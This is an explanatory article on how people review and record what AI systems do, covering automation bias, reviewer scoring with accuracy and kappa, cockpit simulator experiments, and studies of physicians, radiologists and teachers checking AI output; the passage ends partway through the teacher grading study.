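# Human review of AI systems: how people check and record what AI systems do

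## What it means to review an AI system, and how a review is scored

Human review of an AI system means checking what the system does and recording the result. A radiologist reads an AI tool's draft report on a scan and corrects it before it goes into the patient's file. An engineer goes through a week of logs to find out how often a customer-service assistant gave bad advice. An auditor tests whether a company's AI product matches the company's written description of it. Each is a reviewer, someone who checks an AI system's output, its behaviour or a description of it.

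Lawyers and managers more often speak of human oversight, the assigned task of monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight by those two activities and add that it must be deliberate. A person has to be assigned the job and trained for it, so an employee who happens to spot a mistake does not count. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. That is the right standard, but it is hard to measure because nobody can observe a harm that was prevented. It is easier to count the faults a reviewer catches and misses.

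### What a reviewer looks at

A single output is the simplest thing to review. If the output is a diagnosis, for example, someone with enough time and knowledge could determine whether it is right.

Reviewing a system's behaviour over many runs is harder than reviewing one output, because the finding is a rate, which no single run can establish. If a system errs in one run out of twenty, a reviewer who reads ten runs has a 60% chance of seeing no error (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Reviewers usually work from transcripts, which log a run's instructions, messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. Gaube and colleagues' framework separates the review of single outputs from the review of behaviour over many runs. In its real-time layer, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, while in its systemic layer, a designer watches for drift across many cases and may retrain the model. The framework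 also has a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces regulations and contracts.

A reviewer can also check a written description of the system. The description records system properties, which are facts a person can check, such as how often the system errs, what it refuses and which of its actions need approval. Gaube and colleagues offer a template with fields for the system's level of autonomy, its known failure modes and who has authority to halt it. When they filled it in for a hiring system, they noticed that two people held the oversight role and that each might leave the work to the other. Reviewing individual hiring decisions would not have revealed this problem. Reviewers rarely have a set of correct answers to compare a description against, so one common check is to have two people fill in the same fields separately and compare their answers.

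### Approving and monitoring

People have used the phrase "human in the loop" for everything from a worker who labels training examples to a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring algorithm. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish roles causally, by what happens if the person does nothing. If the process then yields no output, the person is in the loop. If the output goes ahead anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. A well-known scale of automation treats the difference between these roles as a single step. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. But a reviewer who does nothing halts the work at level five and lets everything through at level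 six.

One person can be both in the loop and on the loop. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver is in the loop for lane changes, which the driver must confirm, and on the loop for the choice of route, which the car makes by itself unless the driver overrides it. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person can set the braking thresholds beforehand, which Baum and Laux count as a further, anticipatory way of being on the loop.

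Their other two modes concern when the review happens. Synchronous review happens early enough to change the output being reviewed, while asynchronous review happens after the output has taken effect and can only improve later ones. A clerk who checks a whole day's decisions in one batch, before any of them goes out, is still reviewing synchronously. Reading old transcripts is asynchronous. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed university tutors who did this with students' past conversations with a learning assistant.

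Baum and Laux argue that a person watching a dashboard (the on-the-loop role) can provide oversight, while a person who routinely clicks "approve" on every output provides none, despite having more formal power. They reason that someone whose click keeps the process running is part of the process, whereas an overseer stands outside it, prepared and able to step in. The same person may do both jobs, but they regard that as a design problem because running a process and judging it conflict. The distinction is partly a matter of definition, since a reviewer who reads each output and rejects the bad ones does useful work whether or not it is called oversight. The two roles also leave different evidence. Approval of each output creates a record of every decision, but an on-the-loop overseer leaves a record only when they intervene, so a log with no interventions may mean that nothing went wrong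 or that nobody was looking.

A review also depends on where the reviewer's judgement comes from. A judge who weighs a risk score against an independent reading of the case could have formed a view without the score. A clinician who has worked for years with an early-warning system may have learned to see danger the way the system models it, and may still do so when deciding to override it. Baum and Laux call the judge's relation to the system complementary and the clinician's hybrid, and they warn that the hybrid kind erodes the independence that a check requires. Such a clinician's agreement with the system is weak evidence that the system is right. Designers try to protect independence with cognitive forcing, meaning interfaces or procedures that make reviewers think for themselves, for example by having them record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

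### Automation bias and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output too readily and to discount contrary evidence. The term comes from research on aviation and medicine and now appears in the EU AI Act. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, gives the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

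Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, distinguishes two errors that people can make when they rely on an automated aid. In an omission error, they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, they follow the aid's directive or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A writer who relies on a spelling checker makes an omission error by leaving in a misspelling that the checker missed, and a commission error by accepting a wrong correction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find evidence of both errors with older automation and of automation bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis. They report that some people follow bad advice because they overlook the cues that something is wrong, and others because they think the system's judgement is better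 than their own.

Researchers who study AI advice often use a different pair of terms: over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI advice, and under-reliance, which it defines as rejecting correct advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts that older work on automation called these misuse and disuse. It argues that any test of a person's ability to catch AI errors must also test whether they leave correct output alone.

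Over-reliance and automation bias are overlapping terms, but they don't mean the same thing. Over-reliance is counted from cases in which the output was wrong and the reviewer accepted it. Automation bias is one possible explanation for those cases. The reviewer may instead have lacked the knowledge to see the fault, or nobody could have seen it. To attribute the error to automation, one needs a comparison with people who did the same task without it. The definition of automation bias also leaves out under-reliance, although a reviewer who rejects good work can do plenty of damage.

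### Why a reliable system is hard to watch

Review may get harder as systems improve, even though there is less to catch. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, gives several reasons to expect this.

Attention is the most familiar of them. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring well once a system has run acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy was to make the operator keep a log, but Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Reviewers can likewise fill in a form without noticing what they are recording.

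Operators who used to run the plant by hand and now only watch it also lose skills that would help in a breakdown, and operators hired later never had them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

The plant's owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check its work. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear on what grounds a human should overrule them. Bainbridge called this kind of checking an "impossible task". This is less of a problem when an answer is easier to check than to produce, as with a filled-in crossword.

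Bainbridge's half-hour figure is for people who watch dials. It does not carry over directly to reviewers of AI outputs, who have something new to read each time, but the problem of rare faults still applies. If one output in 20 is bad, someone who reviews 100 outputs a day sees about five faults a day. If one in 10,000 is bad, they see a fault about once in 100 working days, and on nearly every day they would get the same result by approving everything without reading it.

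### Scoring a review

The following example is invented. An AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty. Reviewer A approves all of them. Reviewer B reads them and rejects 68, with these results:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B rejects | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| B approves | 20 | 912 | 932 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A is right about the 950 sound outputs, an accuracy of 95%. B is right about 30 + 912 = 942 outputs, an accuracy of 94.2%. A therefore scores higher on accuracy than B, despite having done nothing.

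The detection rate, the share of real faults that a reviewer catches, reverses their ranking, since A caught none of the 50 faults and B caught 30, or 60%. B's 20 misses are over-reliance, and B's 38 false alarms, 4% of the sound outputs, are under-reliance. The detection rate is also not enough on its own, because a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes the same point and therefore holds the false-alarm rate fixed before comparing detection rates.

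Cohen's kappa combines both sides in one number. It measures agreement between two sets of labels after subtracting the agreement expected by chance, so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Usually the labels come from two people, but one set can just as well be the correct answers. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give the formula:

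kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement for A is 0.95. A approves 100% of outputs and 95% are sound, so chance agreement is also 1 × 0.95 = 0.95, and kappa is 0 / 0.05 = 0.

B rejects 6.8% of outputs, and 5% are faulty, so B's verdict and the output's true status would both be "faulty" by chance in 0.068 × 0.05 = 0.0034 of cases, and both be "sound" in 0.932 × 0.95 = 0.8854. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.8888. Observed agreement is 0.942, so kappa is (0.942 − 0.8888) / (1 − 0.8888) = 0.0532 / 0.1112, or about 0.48.

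So accuracy alone cannot tell a real review from a rubber stamp. When faults are rare, it mostly measures how rare they are.

Kappa has its own weakness, because it changes with how common the faults are. Kowalska and colleagues show this with two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 dogs' eyes. Kappa was only 0.18 because both examiners passed nearly all the eyes. When Kowalska and colleagues rebalanced the data but kept the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. The same effect applies to the invented reviewer B. With the same 60% detection and 4% false alarms, B's kappa would be about 0.20 if 1% of outputs were faulty and 0.56 if half were. Comparing kappas from two studies is risky without knowing the fault rate in each.

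B could also be stricter or more lenient without being any more perceptive. The model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* makes this exact. Each output gives the checker a noisy reading, which runs higher on average when the output contains an error, and the checker rejects whatever exceeds a cut-off. The probability of a miss is Φ(a − b√I), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a is the cut-off that the permitted false-alarm rate implies, b is the size of the error and I is the precision of the evidence. B's figures correspond to b√I of about 2. Keeping that fixed and moving only the cut-off gives:

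| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Faults caught | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 19 of 50 | 95.9% | 0.46 |
| 4% | 38 | 30 of 50 | 94.2% | 0.48 |
| 10% | 95 | 38 of 50 | 89.3% | 0.37 |

Accuracy is highest in the row where B misses the most faults, and kappa is highest in the middle row. But if a miss means an undetected brain haemorrhage and a false alarm means ten minutes of a radiologist's time, the bottom row is the best choice. To make that choice, a formula must include how bad each kind of error is.

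Calculating any of these scores requires knowing which 50 outputs are faulty, and an organisation usually does not know this. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at what the organisation can see: how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, their reasons, and the time they spend. The paper also cautions that a high correction rate does not by itself mean good oversight. In the example, a reviewer who rejected 68 outputs at random would have the same rejection rate as B but would catch, on average, three or four faults.

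To do better, the organisation has to find out whether at least some outputs are actually faulty, and it has to check approved ones, since those include the faults that reviewers missed. In B's case, a second expert who rechecked 100 approvals would find about two faults. Planting known faults is quicker, but Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer when its failure rate is artificially raised to keep them alert.

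## The cockpit simulator experiments that first measured automation bias

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues planted faults in flight simulators to see what people do when an automated aid is wrong. They defined automation bias and divided it into omission and commission errors. The aids were far simpler than today's AI. They displayed short scripted messages about engines and dials, and nearby displays showed the information that would have exposed a mistake.

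Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe an early result from 1992. Mosier and two colleagues gave some pilots an electronic checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so. Of the pilots who had a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The second figure matters as much as the first because it shows how often pilots made this mistake without an electronic checklist to mislead them.

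### The student experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Skitka's report to NASA describes in detail a study with the same sample size and error rates.

Eighty undergraduates took part, each alone at a computer with a joystick and a box of buttons. Keeping a symbol lined up with a moving circle in one corner of the screen took most of their attention. In a second corner, a square travelled across a map, and they had to press a button whenever it passed a marker. A third corner showed four gauges, and they had to respond within ten seconds when a needle entered a red zone. For half the students, an automated aid in the fourth corner announced these events and told them what to press.

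The eight flights lasted about 67 minutes in all and included 100 events. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, gave no directive for six and gave a wrong one for six. The experimenters told students that the aid could fail in both ways, but that the gauges and map were always right. The other 40 students had the same instruments but no aid.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
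|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported the same error percentages from the published paper. (Skitka's discussion also gives the aided group 65% accuracy on the six silent events, but the mean of 2.44 misses implies 59%.)

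The first row is the strongest evidence, since both groups faced identical events and only the aid differed. The scoring was also lenient, because any button press, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event. The 65% in the second row has no comparison group, because students without the aid received no directives. But those students failed to respond correctly to only 18% of ordinary events, so random slips are unlikely to explain most of the 65%. Students ranged from one who followed none of the six wrong directives to the 46% who followed five or six.

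The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that its directives were about 82% reliable when the true figure was 94%. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. However, they answered that question after the flights, so some may have agreed as a way of explaining their own behaviour.

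### Professional pilots

Students taking part in an experiment for course credit have little reason to care about an imaginary aircraft. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco on displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots during preparation of five other indicators of an engine fire.

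Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. This is a problem for anyone who relies on written reasons as evidence of review, because a reviewer who approves first and explains later may, in good faith, record checks that never happened.

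Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, though they also cite a 2023 mammography study in which less experienced radiologists more readily followed wrong AI advice. The experiment with pilots had no group flying without automation, so on its own it can't show how many of the pilots' errors the automation caused. The student experiment included that comparison, but in a much less realistic setting.

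### What reduced the errors

Skitka next tried several remedies at once on 144 students, who flew four flights of the same task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. Some received the word "Verify" with every directive. The experimenters also told one group that they could check the aid against the instruments and a second group that they must. They told a third group that people tend to over-rely on such aids, and explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.

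| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must verify | 3.31 (55%) |
| Explanation of automation bias, and you must verify | 2.59 (43%) |

Only the explanation of automation bias made a statistically significant difference. Students who received it made about a third fewer commission errors than those given the ordinary instructions, but they still followed more than two in five wrong directives. The "Verify" prompt and the second crew member had no detectable effect.

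Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six silent events, or 31%, and neither their instructions nor having a partner reduced these omission errors. The published abstract by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise reports that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that teams did no better than individuals on either.

It is surprising that a second crew member did not help crews catch more events. If two people watch independently and each misses 31% of events, both miss the same event only about 10% of the time. An improvement that large would have been hard to overlook in 96 crews. One reason may be that people put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Another may be that the experimenters had given the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilots could press the buttons. The result is therefore evidence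 against adding a busy colleague, but weaker evidence against adding a second person whose only job is to check. This distinction matters for rules such as the EU AI Act's requirement that two people verify certain biometric identifications.

Making people accountable for their work had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on the professional pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports this pattern for both students and commercial pilots. But this is a correlation, and careful people may feel accountable because they are careful.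 If so, telling others that they are accountable would change little. The instruction may also have added nothing for professional pilots because they already felt accountable.

### Not looking, or looking and disbelieving

A person who follows a wrong directive from an automated aid may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and trusted the aid more. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. They need different remedies, because showing someone the gauge reading helps only if they would have believed it.

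Skitka tried to separate the two with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students decided 18 times which engine to shut down, under different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges, from 50% to 90%. When each choice that followed the computer was scored as +1 and each choice that followed the gauges as −1, the average was 0.01. Most students went with the more reliable source. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor also gave averages close to zero.

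Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people fail to check. This fits the students' results, but the scenarios are weak evidence about behaviour in a cockpit because they gave people the conflicting readings, the exact reliabilities and time to think. The pilots also reasoned well in their questionnaire, after they had shut down the engine. Later experiments with automated aids found all three possible failures: some people did not check fully, some discounted a contradictory reading, and some looked at it without taking it in.

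The scenarios did show a different bias, towards taking action. In the reactor case, students leaned towards whichever source indicated that the reactor should be shut down, with an average of 0.36 when that source was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges. The false fire warning also called for action while the other indicators gave no reason to act, so some apparent deference to machines may be a preference for acting when a disaster seems possible.

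In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed an explanation of automation bias based on attention. Someone with several things to do gives less attention to whatever the automation seems to be handling well. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the person comes to think checking is unnecessary and checks even less. When the aid eventually fails, they either don't look at the instruments or look without noticing that the readings conflict with the aid. On this account, omission and commission errors have the same cause. Parasuraman and Manzey also connect both to excessive trust. Jovchevski and colleagues report from their review that bias tends to be worse when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis.

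The student experiment supports only part of this. The aided students clearly paid less attention to the gauges and map, but they did no better than the others at the joystick task and reported just as much effort. If the aid freed up attention, it is unclear where that attention went. Competition between tasks also can't fully explain automation bias, because a 2017 review that Jovchevski and colleagues cite found the bias in people doing a single task, such as interpreting a heart tracing. Much review of AI output is also a single task. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), for instance, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports, and either accepted or flagged each one.

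### Whether checking less is rational

Checking less may have been a sensible use of the students' attention rather than a bias. Checking takes effort, the aid was nearly always right, and the students who had it scored five points higher overall.

In the table, the aided students gave 11.2 more correct responses than the other group on the 88 ordinary events. They gave 2.3 fewer on the events where the aid was silent and 3.9 fewer on those where it was wrong, for a net gain of 5. By this rough measure, even careless use of this aid was better than having no aid, if every error counts the same. But a student who used the aid's prompts and stayed as watchful as the unaided group would have scored about 95 instead of 89. It is unclear whether anyone could do both at once, since part of the aid's appeal is that it reduces the need to look.

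The objection is strong for omission errors. Four of the six events that the aid missed were on the gauges, where a needle returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. To be sure of catching those four, a student had to look at the gauges every ten seconds for 67 minutes, which is about 400 looks, or 100 per event. This may also be why training did not help, since a silent aid, unlike a wrong directive, doesn't give a trained person a cue to check anything at a particular moment.

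Commission errors are harder to excuse. Let p be the chance that a directive is wrong, L the cost of following a wrong one and c the cost of checking. If a check always exposes the error, checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

The aid gave 94 directives, six of them wrong, so the chance that a directive was wrong was about 6.4%. Checking was worthwhile if a mistake was more than about 16 times as bad as having to glance at the gauge. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at 82%, and by that estimate a mistake had to be only five or six times as bad. Perhaps it wasn't even that bad for a student with no stake in the outcome.

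In their questionnaire answers, the pilots judged it safer to keep the engine running if there was no second sign of fire. A fire warning does create pressure to act quickly, which makes it riskier to take time to check, but the pilots' answers don't support defending the shutdown on those grounds.

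## Physicians reviewing a heart-sound classifier that was made to fail

The aids in the cockpit experiments failed at a fixed rate, but an AI system in a hospital can also get worse over time, for example when its inputs become faulty or its patients no longer resemble those in its training data. Its reviewer then has to notice that the system is malfunctioning as well as catch individual errors. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians could do this. They gave 48 physicians an AI for classifying heart sounds and lowered its accuracy in steps from 90% to zero.

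The physicians listened to 40 recordings in four blocks of ten and classified each as normal or abnormal. Half the recordings in every block were abnormal. The screen showed the patient's age group and sex, two visualisations of the sound, and the AI's answer. The experimenters had edited the AI's answers by hand to get the error rates they wanted. They told the physicians that the AI had scored 96% in validation. In the last block, where all the AI's answers were wrong, they also paired each sound with visualisations of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

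Of the 48 participants, 11 were experienced doctors, 19 were residents and 18 were final-year medical students, so "physicians" is a slightly loose term. Experience did not affect the results.

| Block | AI's accuracy | Physicians' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | above 60%, but below physicians' unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | above 50%, but below physicians' unaided accuracy |
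| 4 | 0% | 58.3% |

The physicians would have scored higher by copying the AI in the first block and by working without it in the other three, but they had no way of knowing which approach was better in each block.

Every output in the last block was faulty, so that block also gives a direct detection rate. The physicians caught 58% of the faults, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

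After the experiment, six of the 48 (12.5%) reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the experimenters asked explicitly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) did.

A physician who is right 75% of the time without help, and who errs independently of the AI, would disagree with it on about three of the ten recordings in block 1, four or five in block 2, five in block 3, and seven or eight in block 4. With so few recordings, the first steps of the AI's decline are easy to miss, but the last one is large. However, a disagreement only shows that one of the two is wrong, and the procedure never gave physicians the right answer.

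Feedback might not have been enough either. DHInsights describes two experiments, led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, in which an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a treatment. Physicians saw whether the patients recovered, but their judgements of the treatment still followed the AI's classification, even when the treatment had no effect.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

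Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of the physicians to cognitive forcing. These physicians went through five steps for each recording:

1. They listened to it as often as they liked.
2. They classified it and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.
3. The AI's answer appeared.
4. They could listen again.
5. They gave a final classification and confidence rating, which could differ from the first.

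The other half saw the AI's answer before listening, and classified each recording once.

This procedure is meant to reduce anchoring, in which people who see the AI's answer first may treat it as a starting point and listen for evidence that supports it. People who have already committed to their own answer can compare it with the AI's, and a disagreement gives them a reason to check again.

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where it includes checklists, diagnostic time-outs and having to rule out an alternative diagnosis. Its record there was already mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which mental health professionals trained in debiasing made fewer diagnostic errors in written cases, and a study in which training medical students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors.

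*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) made cognitive forcing prominent in research on AI advice. In the study, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and then chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then revise. Buçinca and colleagues counted all three of these designs as cognitive forcing.

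| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI | no suggestion | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse than those who had never seen the wrong suggestion. Accuracy over all the questions did not improve (57% with forcing and 56% without), so forcing must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from roughly 72% to 67% on those questions, so the drop in over-reliance came with some increase in under-reliance.

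The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports interrupting people in some way more than it supports having them judge first. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, the benefit was clear only among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking.

In the heart-sound study, cognitive forcing, which had physicians judge before seeing the AI's answer, made no difference to overall accuracy. In the last block, physicians who judged first were correct 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

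That gap of 12.5 points is uncertain because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. Schlicker and colleagues did find a statistically significant interaction, meaning that the difference between the groups changed across the blocks. But the published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the gap in the last block that runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. This rules out a large benefit in that block, but does not show whether judging first did any harm.

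The group that judged first also gives the clearest evidence that the AI misled people. Their first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the earlier ones, so the recordings had not become harder and the mismatched visualisations had not noticeably confused them. Their accuracy fell after they saw the AI's answer. Since the AI was always wrong in that block, it disagreed only with correct first answers, and anyone who switched to match it gave up a correct answer.

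### Why forcing may have failed

Cognitive forcing gets reviewers to form a judgement but not to stand by it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians came to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that judged first, confidence in those first answers had fallen by the third block, though their accuracy had not. Trust in the AI fell more slowly, and across both groups it dropped only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. A physician who has heard that the AI is 96% accurate and keeps disagreeing with it may reasonably conclude that their own judgement is at fault.

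Schlicker and colleagues call this interpretation tentative. If it is right, having physicians judge first could backfire, because every disagreement with the classifier would look to them like their own mistake. This would be strong automation bias, in which people examine the case themselves but still believe the machine.

The task may matter too. In the meal experiment, the simulated AI's mistake was to overlook an ingredient that people could see in the photograph, so a second look could settle the question. Physicians who listen to a faint murmur again may be just as unsure as they were the first time. On average, they rated their own skill at listening to hearts 3 out of 5.

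The comparison group was also fairly engaged, since those physicians had a recording to listen to and had to enter their own classification and confidence every time. In many workplaces, a reviewer can accept an output with one click. Forcing might do more for someone who would otherwise hardly look, but this experiment did not test that.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure, a study with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI help with diagnosis, clinicians scored 85% when they consulted the AI first and 82% when they consulted it second, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who consulted it first did significantly better, by 8.9%. The AI scored 87% by itself, so clinicians in that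 trial had little to gain from resisting it. That can't explain the results from the last block of the heart-sound study, where resisting the AI was always right.

### Too much weight and too little

Other experts have been harder to sway. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates, which gave 560 AI-aided assessments. Rosbach and colleagues counted an assessment as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing.

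In 38 of the 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to its wrong answer. In another 29, an expert corrected an earlier error after seeing the AI's correct advice. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts were generally reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was correct.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong to begin with, so the chance that an expert gave in to wrong advice was higher than 7%. But people who estimate the same image twice will sometimes cross the threshold without any advice. No group repeated the task without AI, so it is unclear how many of the 38 reversals the AI caused.

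The AI did slightly more harm than good by the threshold measure. But the experts' estimates came closer to the truth on average, and their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. A ten-second countdown did not make harmful reversals more common, but the estimates in those cases were off by 28 points instead of 19. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

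*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists clearly under-relied on AI. In the study, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probabilities on the screen. Judged against the average opinion of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance.

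They did not simply ignore the AI, since their estimates moved towards its predictions. To work out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the AI's prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. A radiologist who correctly combined this evidence with their own reading would have b = d = 1, as long as the first term counted only what the AI added to that reading. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so a radiologist treats evidence of 9 to 1 from the AI as if it were less than 2 to 1, and odds of 9 to 1 from their own reading as about 7 to 1.

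The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray, so they counted some evidence twice. This mistake did the most harm to accuracy when the prediction was uncertain. Predictions between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, when a correct combination would have lowered them. Confident predictions that an abnormality was absent made radiologists more accurate, uncertain predictions made them less accurate, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

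Moehring described similar behaviour among fact-checkers in an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025). They sometimes overrode an AI even when its confidence was 95%. For the fact-checkers, the main cause was overconfidence in their own information.

But radiologists can also rely too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%. These radiologists may have relied on the AI more than those in Agarwal and colleagues' study because they saw a single suggested category rather than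 probabilities, which are easier to discount. The early run of correct suggestions may also have contributed.

Someone who gives an AI about the same weight whatever its quality will under-rely on a good one and over-rely on a bad one. The heart-sound physicians did both within 40 recordings. Telling them to trust the AI less might have helped them in the last block, but it would probably have hurt them in the first.

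### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

The heart-sound study also had no group that received the same wrong answers from another physician. People defer to colleagues too, so some of the apparent automation bias may be deference to advice from any source.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the two in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The experimenters randomly varied whether the mark supposedly came from a colleague or an AI grading system. They also varied whether it was too harsh (four answers were correct, so the work deserved 8) or too lenient (one was correct, so it deserved 2). The teachers then gave their own mark.

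The outcome was the "grading fairness gap", the absolute difference between the mark the teacher gave and the fair mark. Despite its name, it does not compare groups of students. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3.

| Mark under review | Gap, colleague's label | Gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
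| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30, or 22% of the gap under the colleague's label, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. The raw averages differ by 0.20, or 14%.

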